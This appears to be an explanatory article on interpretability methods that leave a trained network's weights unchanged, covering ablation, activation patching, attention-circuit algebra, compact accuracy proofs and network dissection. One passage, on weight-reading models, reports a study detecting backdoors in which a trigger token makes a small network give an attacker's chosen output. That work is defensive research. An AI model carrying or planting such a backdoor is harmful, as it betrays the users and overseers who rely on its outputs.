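# Interpretability methods that leave a trained model's weights and architecture unchanged

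## What it means to explain a network without changing it

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers often do this by switching off part of the network, holding a neuron at an extreme value, or rebuilding a layer so that its units match concepts people can name. *Unmodified-model methods* instead leave the network's weights, its layers and the activations of the run under study unchanged. They use the weights, recordings of activations on ordinary inputs, small separate models fitted to those recordings, derivatives, or the network's responses to altered inputs.

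### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products, adds a constant and passes the total through a fixed curve:

$$y = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

The $w_i$ are the neuron's weights and $b$ is its bias. Training sets these numbers, and afterwards they are the same for every input. People usually call all of them "the weights". The curve $\sigma$ is the activation function. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result $y$ is the neuron's activation, and it changes from input to input.

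Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Write $a^{(0)}$ for the input and $f^{(l)}$ for what layer $l$ computes. Then

$$a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad l = 1, \dots, L,$$

and $a^{(L)}$ is the output. Working through this chain once, from first layer to last, is a forward pass. The activations it leaves behind are a complete record of what the network did with one input. The weights, together with the architecture (which layers there are and how they connect), settle what it would do with any input at all, though not in a form that anyone can simply read off.

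Much current work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called its embedding. Each token then has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any point, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, an "unembedding" matrix converts the last state of the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

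Two sorts of layer alternate along the way. The MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") consist of ordinary neurons and treat each token's vector separately. The attention layers move information between tokens, and each consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position $i$, one head computes

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head takes from the stream and what it puts back, and the attention pattern $A$ fixes how much each earlier position contributes. The weights are the same for every text; $A$ depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they left aside a rescaling step that real models include. The additive form carries over to large models all the same, and much of what follows depends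 on it: a head's contribution to the stream is a separate term in a sum.

The gradient of an output is the list of rates at which it changes when each input changes slightly. On the input (2, 1), a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −3 and bias 1 has a total of 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, so its activation is 2 and its gradient is (2, −3). On the input (0, 1), the total is −2 and the activation is 0. The gradient is (0, 0) because a small change to either input leaves the total negative. Suppose the layer also has a second ReLU neuron with weights 1 and 1 and no bias. On (2, 1), the two neurons output 2 and 3, and their gradients form the rows (2, −3) and (1, 1) of a table called the layer's Jacobian, which contains the rate at which each output changes with each input. The first column is (2, 1), so raising the first input by 0.1 raises the outputs by 0.2 and 0.1, to 2.2 and 3.1.

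The Jacobian of a chain of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians. A backward pass uses this to compute the gradient of a single output, working from the last layer to the first with only the weights and the values from the forward pass. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) took a vision transformer trained to recognise everyday sounds from spectrograms (pictures of a sound, with time along one side and frequency along the other). Without altering the network, they differentiated the activations of its sixth layer with respect to the spectrogram. The largest values were in mid-to-high frequency bands at a few distinct moments, where a small change to the sound would change that layer's activations most.

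### Three ways of changing a network in order to explain it

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to some other uninformative value. Ablating an attention head drops one term from the sum in the residual stream, and the later layers run on what remains. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a language model that, given examples in which every sum is one too high, continues the pattern and answers 7 to 3 + 3. When certain attention heads were ablated, the share of off-by-one answers fell to 0% and the share of correct sums rose to 100%. The model could still add but no longer added the extra one. Three different replacement values gave the same result, which is reassuring, although ablation results are not always this consistent.

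Clamping holds a neuron at a chosen value, often an extreme one, to see how the output changes. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) clamped a neuron in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B that earlier analysis had linked to the word "dog". It set the neuron to a series of fixed values from −500 to 500 while the model completed the phrase "My favourite animal is", and measured the probability that the next word would be "dog". That probability should change if the neuron is related to dogs. The experimenter decides how far to move a neuron, and other papers have chosen differently. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) used the 1st and 99th percentiles of each neuron's recorded values, which kept each neuron within its usual range, though the combination of many neurons near their extremes at once may still be one that never occurs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026)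 multiplied a neuron's own value by factors from 0 to 2. The neuron helps the model name a state's capital, and in most of the examples scaling it changed the top answer from the capital to the state, in one case from "Austin" to "Texas". Multiplying by 0 is the same as ablation, so the two methods overlap.

Building in an interpretive layer is a more thorough change. Concept whitening, from Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaces one of an image classifier's normalization layers with a module whose axes stand for named concepts such as "airplane" or "bed". An ordinary batch-normalization layer shifts and rescales each channel (the output of one filter) so that it has mean zero and standard size. Whitening also removes the correlations between channels. If $Z$ holds the activations of many examples, $\mu$ their mean and $\Sigma$ their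 covariance, the whitened activations are

$$\psi(Z) = W\,(Z - \mu \mathbf{1}^T), \qquad W^T W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

This condition does not fix $W$ completely. For any rotation matrix $Q$, the product $Q^T W$ also meets it, since $(Q^T W)^T (Q^T W) = W^T Q Q^T W = W^T W$. Concept whitening searches for the rotation under which example images of concept 1 score highest on axis 1, images of concept 2 on axis 2, and so on. The concept images were objects cropped from MS COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. Training alternates between ordinary classification updates, which adjust the layers on both sides of the module while $Q$ stays fixed, and an update after every 20 batches that adjusts only $Q$.

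An already trained model needed only one more pass through the data. On the scene-recognition benchmark Places365, top-1 accuracy fell from 53.6% to 53.3% for VGG16 and from 54.5% to 53.9% for ResNet18, and rose by 0.2 points for two other architectures. The axes also became interpretable. With the module late in ResNet18, the ten images scoring highest on each axis all showed the intended concept. With the module in the second layer, the images scoring highest on the "airplane" axis showed pale objects on blue backgrounds, apparently the closest that such an early layer can come to representing an airplane.

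Chen and colleagues proposed their whitening module to fix what they saw as a weakness in every attempt to read concepts out of a finished network. Ordinary training does not require a network to keep a concept in one neuron or along one direction, so a method that looks for such a direction depends on an assumption that may be false. In the ResNet18 they examined, the representations of images of different concepts lay in roughly the same direction from the origin. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.74 (1 means identical directions), compared with 0.05 after whitening.

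This is a serious objection to reading directions naively, but part of it is easy to address. Anyone can centre and whiten recorded activations without changing the network, and Chen and colleagues call the centring problem fairly easy to solve. The extra epoch of training, however, changes weights throughout the network and produces a different model with similar accuracy.

### Four senses of "unchanged"

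Papers differ on how to separate methods that explain a network as it is from methods that change it. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020), Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues call an approach *passive* if it tries to extract understandable patterns from a trained network, and *active* if it changes the architecture or the training process to make the network easier to interpret. Most active methods add a penalty to the training objective. Concept whitening is also active, because it adds a module to the network and retrains it.

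Passive methods can still change a network's inputs or activations. Zhang and colleagues count LIME as passive, although it perturbs an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the responses. They also include a technique that attaches a multiplier to every channel in the network and shrinks as many multipliers as possible towards zero while keeping the prediction the same, which alters the activations. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) similarly divides methods into those applied during training and those applied after it, which puts neuron ablation in the same group as looking at which images excite a neuron.

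*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) separates observation-based approaches, which leave the architecture and parameters unchanged, from intervention-based ones, which alter "the network or its inputs". By that rule, perturbing an input, as LIME does, is an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also counts changes to inputs as interventions, and sorts interventions by whether they act on inputs, activations, learned representations or parameters.

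Much of the disagreement goes away once "unchanged" splits into four separate conditions.

- The *weights* are untouched if every number that training fixed keeps its value.
- The *architecture* is untouched if no layer has come or gone.
- The *activations* are untouched if the equation $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$ holds at every layer of the run, so that each value inside the network follows from the one before it by the network's own computation.
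- The *inputs* are natural if they resemble what the network met in training or meets in use.

A method can satisfy any of these and fail another. The table sorts the common methods, including these four. Dataset examples are the inputs in a dataset that activate a neuron most strongly. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from recorded activations. A lens turns a middle layer's activation into a ranking of words the model might output. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents activations using a few active features out of many.

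| Method | Weights untouched | Architecture untouched | Activations untouched | Inputs natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | yes | yes | no run needed | no input needed |
| Dataset examples | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Probes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lenses | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradients at a given input | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Input edits | yes | yes | yes | often not |
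| Ablation and clamping | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Activation patching | yes | yes | no | yes, in each run |
| Autoencoder spliced into the run | yes | no | no | yes |
| Retraining, as in concept whitening | no | no, if it adds a layer | yes, but in a new model | yes |

The first six rows are unmodified-model methods and the last four are not.

Activation patching is the method most likely to mislead, because it changes the network's computation while leaving its weights unchanged. Researchers run the network on one input, store the activation of some component, and insert it into a run on another input. Cirillo and colleagues' sound classifier correctly classified recordings of a vacuum cleaner and of rain. When they repeated the rain run with the vacuum-cleaner activation inserted in the MLP of the first transformer block, the score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the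 prediction switched. The weights stayed the same, but the MLP's output no longer followed from its input, and the later blocks processed a mixture that neither recording would have produced.

Keeping the weights unchanged is a rather weak condition. Setting a head's output to zero during the run has exactly the same effect on the result as setting that head's $W_O$ to zero in the stored file. The first is classed as an edit to activations, even though nobody would say that the second, an edit to weights, leaves the model alone.

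Input edits are the reverse case. Covering half of a photograph or swapping a name in a sentence is an intervention in the full sense, since the researcher sets something to a value it would not have had and observes the effect. But the network processes the edited input as it would any other, so the layer equation holds throughout. The last column shows the drawback. A photograph with a grey square in the middle may be unlike anything the network was trained on, and then the activations are not typical of the network, even though it computed them itself.

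An autoencoder that is trained on recorded activations and used only to analyze them belongs with the probes. If it is spliced into the forward pass, later layers receive its reconstruction of the activation, which is never quite the original. Other tools can also be used in both ways. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe TransformerLens, a widely used software library, as allowing researchers to store activations during a forward pass and, through the same hooks, to modify, remove or replace them. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used the directions that probes find both to measure a property and to steer the model along them. Which row a study belongs in therefore depends on how the researchers used the tool or direction.

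### Three reasons for leaving the model alone

Supporters of unmodified-model methods can point to three advantages. Each is plausible, and each needs testing.

One is that the explanation concerns the model that made the decision. This is a strong argument against retraining. If someone asks why a ResNet18 already in service labelled a photograph as it did, they are not asking about the whitened ResNet18. Both models are right on about 54% of images, but they can easily be right on different ones, and the similarity figures showed that their internal geometry differs a great deal. The argument no longer applies if the operator puts the whitened model into service, because that model then makes the decisions.

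A method can leave a model unchanged and still describe it inaccurately. *Bypass Observation* (2026) proposes a way to read out every chosen layer while a language model runs, without feeding the readout back into the model, so that observing the model does not affect what it computes next. The design also allows for a separately trained translator that would summarise the readouts in plain language, but the paper notes that someone would have to check whether the translator is faithful.

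Another advantage of these methods is that, with natural inputs, they cannot push the network into unnatural states. Many researchers worry about such states, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an unsolved question whether perturbation methods can avoid forcing models to operate outside their training distribution. How much the unnaturalness matters needs testing. It seems to have mattered little in the off-by-one experiment, where using a zero, an average or a value specific to each example led to the same answer.

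Studying a network only in its natural states also limits what an investigator can learn. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart only with a magnet, not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up. Their example from language models is refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, an investigator can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that is visible in activations and information the model uses, and turns to activation patching for that reason. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly distinguishes between viewing an attention pattern, which shows what the model attended to,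 and ablating the head, which shows what would happen without it. To learn what would happen without the head, an investigator may have to accept some unnatural states or find an input edit that has the same effect.

The last advantage is that the interpreter has fewer choices to make, though some remain. The three clamping studies above used three different ways to push a neuron, an ablation needs a replacement value, and anyone who builds in a concept layer has to decide beforehand which concepts the network should have (Chen and colleagues drew theirs from a bank of 80). Collecting dataset examples still requires choosing the dataset and deciding what the top images have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* asks how to avoid imposing human bias on explanations under the heading of dataset examples, the method that leaves everything unchanged in the table above.

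## Reading the weights alone

Recorded activations cover only the inputs that someone chose to record, while the weights apply to every input. Atkinson (2024) therefore asks, in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, why researchers don't simply train a model to turn weights into explanations, and some have tried this. The older approach is to multiply weight matrices together until the result connects things that already have names, such as words.

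### Where a head attends and what it copies

The easiest case is a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs. Besides $W_V$ and $W_O$, each head has two matrices that produce its attention pattern. $W_Q$ turns the residual stream at the current position $i$ into a vector called the query, and $W_K$ turns the stream at each position $j$ up to $i$ into a key. The dot product of query and key is a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

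$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\big).$$

In a one-layer model, $x_i$ is simply the token's embedding, $W_E t_i$, where $t_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in that token's place. Leaving aside position information and rescaling, the logits at position $i$ are then

$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\, t_j ,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $h$ runs over the heads. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the output scores. The first term is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can represent only how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

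Every head adds two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

- The *QK circuit*, $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$, fixes where the head attends. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the score that a head at token $a$ gives to an earlier token $b$.
- The *OV circuit*, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, fixes what the head copies. Column $b$ lists how much the logit of each possible next token changes if the head attends fully to $b$.

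The attention pattern varies from text to text, but the QK circuit that produces it is fixed. Large entries in the two tables combine into patterns of three tokens. For example, Elhage and colleagues found a head in one of their models that raised the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", when the current token was "K" and "Israel" appeared earlier in the text.

### One head worked out by hand

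Take a vocabulary of "black", "white" and "and", with two-dimensional embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). These are the columns of $W_E$. The rows of $W_U$ belong to the same tokens in the same order:

$$W_E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_U=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_OW_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_Q^TW_K=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

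For the OV circuit, multiply from the right:

$$W_OW_VW_E=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_U\,(W_OW_VW_E)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-1\\1&0&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the labels put back, the result reads as follows.

| Effect on the logit of | attending to "black" | attending to "white" | attending to "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black" | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "white" | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "and" | −1 | −1 | 2 |

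"Black" promotes "white", "white" promotes "black", and "and" promotes itself. The QK circuit has the rows (−1, 0, 1), (0, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −2). The last row means that a head at "and" attends to either colour (score 1) far more than to "and" (score −2).

The two tables and the direct path determine the prediction for any text. For "black and", the scores 1 and −2 become attention shares of 95% and 5%, so the head changes the logits of "black", "white" and "and" by about −0.05, 0.91 and −0.86. The direct path contributes 1, 1 and −2, which alone would give each colour a probability of 49%. Adding the head raises "white" to 72% and lowers "black" to 28%.

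A real table is too large to read this way. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarized it using eigenvectors. Here, an eigenvector is a mixture of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and that multiple is the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that the mixture raises its own logits, which is a kind of copying. Compared with random matrices, which have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their models were significantly copying.

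In the small example the nonzero eigenvalues are 3, for the mixture (1, 1, −2), and −1, for (1, −1, 0). The first means that the head raises colours in general after seeing a colour, and the second means that it favours the other colour in the pair over the one it saw. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this summary is imperfect, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

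### How two heads repeat a sequence

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use what a first-layer head has written into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models do this mainly to continue sequences that have appeared before. They call the heads responsible *induction heads*. For example, if the text so far is "black and white black", then "and" is a sensible guess for the next token because it followed "black" the first time.

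1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's information forward. The stream at "and" now also records that "black" came just before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "black". Its keys read what the first head wrote, so the key at "and" matches.
3. The induction head attends to "and", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "and".

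The algebra is the same as before, with one extra factor. Substituting the first head's output into the second head's key gives the score a term

$$t_i^T\,\big(W_E^T\, W_Q^{(2)T} W_K^{(2)}\; W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)}\, W_E\big)\, t_{j-1}.$$

The head can work as described only if the bracketed table has large entries where its two tokens match and the second head's OV circuit copies. Both conditions can be checked without any text. Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by how positive the eigenvalues of the table and the OV circuit were, and all the induction heads lay in the corner where both were most positive.

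The heads were picked out by the size of the first product, but a large product need not have positive eigenvalues, so the sign is separate evidence. Size here means the norm of the product of the second head's $W_Q^T W_K$ and the first head's $W_O W_V$, divided by the norms of the two factors, minus the value that random matrices would give. The evidence also includes a run of the model on repeated random tokens and an ablation check.

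Because of a bug in the matrix library, the published diagram of which heads compose showed a different quantity from the one intended. The corrected diagram still supported the main result but showed more composition, including two induction heads that also rely on a head attending to the last several tokens.

### Weight directions as words

The OV circuit is readable because it starts and ends at tokens. Multiplying by $W_U$ also converts any direction that a component writes into the stream into token logits. Suppose the small model also had an MLP neuron with output weights (−2, 0.5). Then $W_U(-2, 0.5)^T = (2, -0.5, -1.5)$, so each unit of activation would add 2 to the logit of "black". Ignoring rescaling, this is the neuron's full effect if it is in the last layer. In an earlier layer, it is only the direct effect, since later layers also read what the neuron writes.

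*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) extends the idea to all of a transformer's parameters by projecting them into the space of vocabulary items. The projection also works on changes in weights. Applied to the difference between GPT-2's parameters before and after fine-tuning to judge the sentiment of film reviews, it gave words that characterise sentiment towards films. Researchers also project activations into vocabulary space, using methods called lenses.

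Singular value decomposition helps to choose which directions to translate. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

each of which reads the input along one direction $v_k$ and writes along one direction $u_k$ with strength $\sigma_k$. The directions of one matrix are at right angles to each other. If a few strengths are much larger than the rest, a few pieces nearly reproduce the matrix.

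The small OV circuit, whose singular values are 3, 1 and 0, shows that keeping only the largest piece can be misleading. That piece alone gives a table in which "black" promotes "black" and "white" equally, by 0.5 each. The swap that makes the model continue "black and" with "white" is entirely in the second piece.

### Accuracy proved from the weights

An interpretation of the weights can also be used to prove a guarantee about a model's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head, no MLPs and a 32-dimensional residual stream, and on average they were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

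The decomposition shows that the QK circuit is nearly rank one, with a largest singular value of around 7,800 and a second of around 13. In that main component, the attention score hardly depends on the current token and rises steadily with the size of the number attended to, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The OV circuit copies the attended number, except for the very smallest numbers.

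Gross and colleagues used interpretations of models to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. They wrote programs that take a model's weights and return a number, and proved for each program that this number never exceeds the true accuracy of any model with the given architecture. Running the program on one model's weights completes the proof for that model, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Where the interpretation doesn't explain what the model does, the program assumes the worst case.

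| Proof | What it takes from the interpretation | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | nothing | about $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the split into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | also that larger numbers get more attention | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank QK | also that the QK circuit is nearly one piece | about $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |

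The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than trying all 16.8 million inputs, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It works because attention takes a weighted average, so a model that answers correctly on every relevant sequence with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other) also answers correctly on the mixtures of those sequences.

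Shorter proofs lose accuracy because they have to handle parts of the model separately. For example, a program could bound a sum $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$ from below by adding the minimum of each part, but the two minima may use different values of $y$. Gross and colleagues moved the average of $g$ over $z$ into the first part, which leaves a small remainder when $g$ barely depends on $z$. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees 34.9% accuracy instead of 70.2%.

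A mistaken interpretation can loosen the bound but can't make it false, which protects against interpreters who see what they expected to see. This holds however the interpretation was produced, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from other methods. Gross and colleagues used one ablation while forming their interpretation, but their bounds don't depend on it.

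Scaling up looks hard. Replacing the whole QK circuit with its largest piece causes a small error. But the circuit is a product of four matrices, and if a program simplifies each one and assumes that the errors combine in the worst way, the estimated error is orders of magnitude above the real one and the proof guarantees nothing. Deeper networks multiply more matrices together, and many also have MLPs, which this network lacked.

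### Models that read weights

The alternative is to train a second model to map weights to an explanation. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, trained a network to take another network's parameters as input and return a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that should reproduce the other network's decisions. They generated many artificial datasets, trained a classifier on each, and trained the tree-generating network to return trees that agreed with each classifier on that classifier's data. After training, the tree-generating network needs only a classifier's parameters to produce a tree.

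Trees produced from the weights alone agreed with the original classifiers on an average of 86.2% of real test cases across eight real datasets, mostly medical and financial. The usual approach queries the classifier and fits a tree to its answers. The best method of this kind reached 73.2%, using made-up inputs because the training data was unavailable. Reading the weights gave the best results on six of the eight datasets.

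In a case study of credit card defaults, trees fitted to made-up clients matched the classifier on an average of 69.2% of real clients over ten trials. Sampling inputs uniformly gave 74.8%, one point below the weight reader's 75.8%. One tree fitted to made-up clients did much worse, matching the classifier on 82.7% of those clients but only 25.3% of real ones.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to read the weights of transformers with only about 2,000 parameters and predict their outputs. When Qwen had to simulate a whole MLP block at once, its accuracy plateaued at 45%, about what it could get from the block's input without using the weights. Accuracy on new target networks reached 99% when Qwen did only the matrix multiplications, one at a time, and ordinary code did the steps in between.

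Kabra and colleagues then trained a version of the reader to answer questions about harmless defects, such as dead neurons, and tested whether its answers would reveal backdoors, where a particular input token makes the network give an attacker's chosen output. They scored it by the chance that a backdoored network is rated more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The reader scored 0.93 on a standard backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture that included disguised ones. On the standard backdoors within the mixture, the better of two hand-made statistics slightly beat the reader, 0.93 to 0.89. On a faint version of the backdoor, the statistic fell to 0.45 while the reader scored 0.77. At the threshold that caught 94% of standard backdoors, the reader also flagged a fifth of clean networks. Kabra and colleagues conclude that it detects statistical correlates of backdoors, not the mechanism.

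Both of these readers had special training. Takehi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can also read raw weights and, for example, name the game that a small network had learned to play. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested the claim about reading weights on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters on five datasets and gave Claude every weight as text, with no tools and no class names.

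Claude was good at reading numbers and doing arithmetic on them. Of the 164 quoted items in Ahmed's tallies, 2 were wrong. From the stored statistics of a barely trained network, Claude correctly inferred that training had lasted about three steps. It also identified CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of animals and vehicles, as the training data for both networks trained on it, with 90% and 92% confidence.

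The controls cast doubt on that success. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still found which four outputs belonged together, but it assumed the standard class order and misidentified all nine class pairs it interpreted. It also named CIFAR-10 as the training data for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. For a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it described animal photographs and identified the output for trees as "frog".

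Ahmed ran most conditions once, with no second scorer, and it may be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights by hand. The renumbering test is still informative, because a reader who followed visual features through the network would not have needed the class order. Claude got the structure from the weights and the names from its memory of famous datasets. A person could easily do the same, though this is harder with an OV circuit, whose rows and columns correspond to tokens with known names, than with an image classifier, whose outputs are only numbered.

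### Why most weights remain unread

Nonlinear layers are the largest obstacle. The path expansion works because attention is linear once the attention pattern is fixed. An MLP neuron's effect depends on where its total input falls on its activation function, and a layer of $n$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off. The input and output weights of one neuron are still readable, but the weights of several layers can't be multiplied into one table. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that attention-only analysis can explain less than one third of the parameters.

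Weights are also hard to interpret when features share directions. In the three-token example, attending to "black" lowers "and" by 1 because the rows of $W_U$ add up to zero, so whatever raises the colours must lower "and". This could be mistaken for something the model learned about language. Three vectors in two dimensions are always linearly dependent, and large models fit far more vectors into each dimension. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many entries in a table of weights are probably side effects of this sharing, and their size alone doesn't distinguish them from connections the model uses. Conversely, a head may have a weight of zero only because another head already does the same job.

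Finally, a claim about weights holds for all inputs, including inputs that never occur. This is useful when every case matters. The 95.3% bound applies to every sequence of four numbers, whereas no set of recorded runs can rule out a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the recordings. Covering all inputs is a drawback when describing what a model does in use. The three-token model gives "black" a probability of 72% after "white and", and gives "white" the same probability after "black and". If people often write "black and" but almost never "white and", the first prediction hardly matters, and finding that out requires looking at text.

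## Recording how neurons respond to ordinary inputs

The simplest way to see how a network behaves in use is to run a dataset through it, record each neuron's activations, and look at the inputs that produced the highest ones. It is difficult to infer from these recordings what a neuron does.

### The inputs that excite a neuron most

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, describe how researchers do this with language models. Kádár and colleagues, for example, ranked five-word stretches of text by how strongly each activated a neuron, then worked out by hand what the top 20 had in common.

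A neuron's top 20 examples are a small and unusual part of the recording. If a neuron reaches an activation of 9 on a few dozen city names and 4 on several thousand dates, its top 20 examples are all city names. The label "city neuron" would fit those examples but leave out the dates, which account for most of the neuron's activity on this corpus.

Sajjad and colleagues list other problems. The labels are subjective, and nobody can look at every neuron in a large model. A neuron may play different roles in different contexts, and several neurons may together represent a concept that none of them represents alone. The method can't find concepts that are missing from the corpus, so some researchers generate artificial inputs that excite a neuron.

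Some of the manual work can be automated. Na and colleagues took the sentences that activated a neuron most, parsed them into words and phrases, and built artificial sentences that featured each phrase. They concluded that the neuron had learned a phrase if its artificial sentences activated the neuron strongly. But these sentences were often ungrammatical, so a neuron that responds to repetition could also pass the test. Other researchers start from a concept, mark which words or sentences in a corpus contain it, and rank the neurons by how well their activations match the marks.

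According to the survey's comparison, none of these methods connects a neuron to the model's prediction. A neuron could respond to every city name in the corpus even if no later layer uses its output.

### Matching neurons to a fixed list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judge with a list of concepts and a score. They studied convolutional image classifiers, where a unit is a filter that the network applies all over the picture, so its activation is a coarse grid of numbers called an activation map. Their image collection, Broden, combines several datasets in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. It covers 1,197 concepts. The procedure needs only forward passes:

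1. Run every image $x$ through the network and record unit $k$'s activation map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and keep the region where it reaches $T_k$. This region is the mask $M_k(x)$.
4. For each concept $c$, compare the mask with the region $L_c(x)$ that people labelled, summing over images:

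$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score, called intersection over union, is the area shared by the mask and the concept region, divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1, so 0.04 is a low threshold. If the mask and the concept region are equally large, a unit can pass when only about 8% of each lies inside the other.

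But the bar is hard to reach for very common concepts. The mask covers about 0.5% of the image area by design. If a concept covers an eighth of that area, as "sky" might, the best possible score is roughly 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even for a unit that activates on nothing else. (The exact limit varies because the sums leave out images with no labels of the concept's category.) Bau and colleagues found that moving the bar changes how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank.

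Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among units with a human-written description that raters had accepted, they accepted the automatic label for 71% in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, but for only 37% in the first. A second group of raters accepted the human-written descriptions 91% and 82% of the time in those layers. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers respond to, and a unit that detects something Broden has no label for can't score well.

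Another experiment tested whether single units are worth labelling. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and leave the network's predictions unchanged. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with single units in this network, although Chen and colleagues objected that it need not do so. The remaining 20% is a useful baseline because it shows that random mixtures of units also match some concepts.

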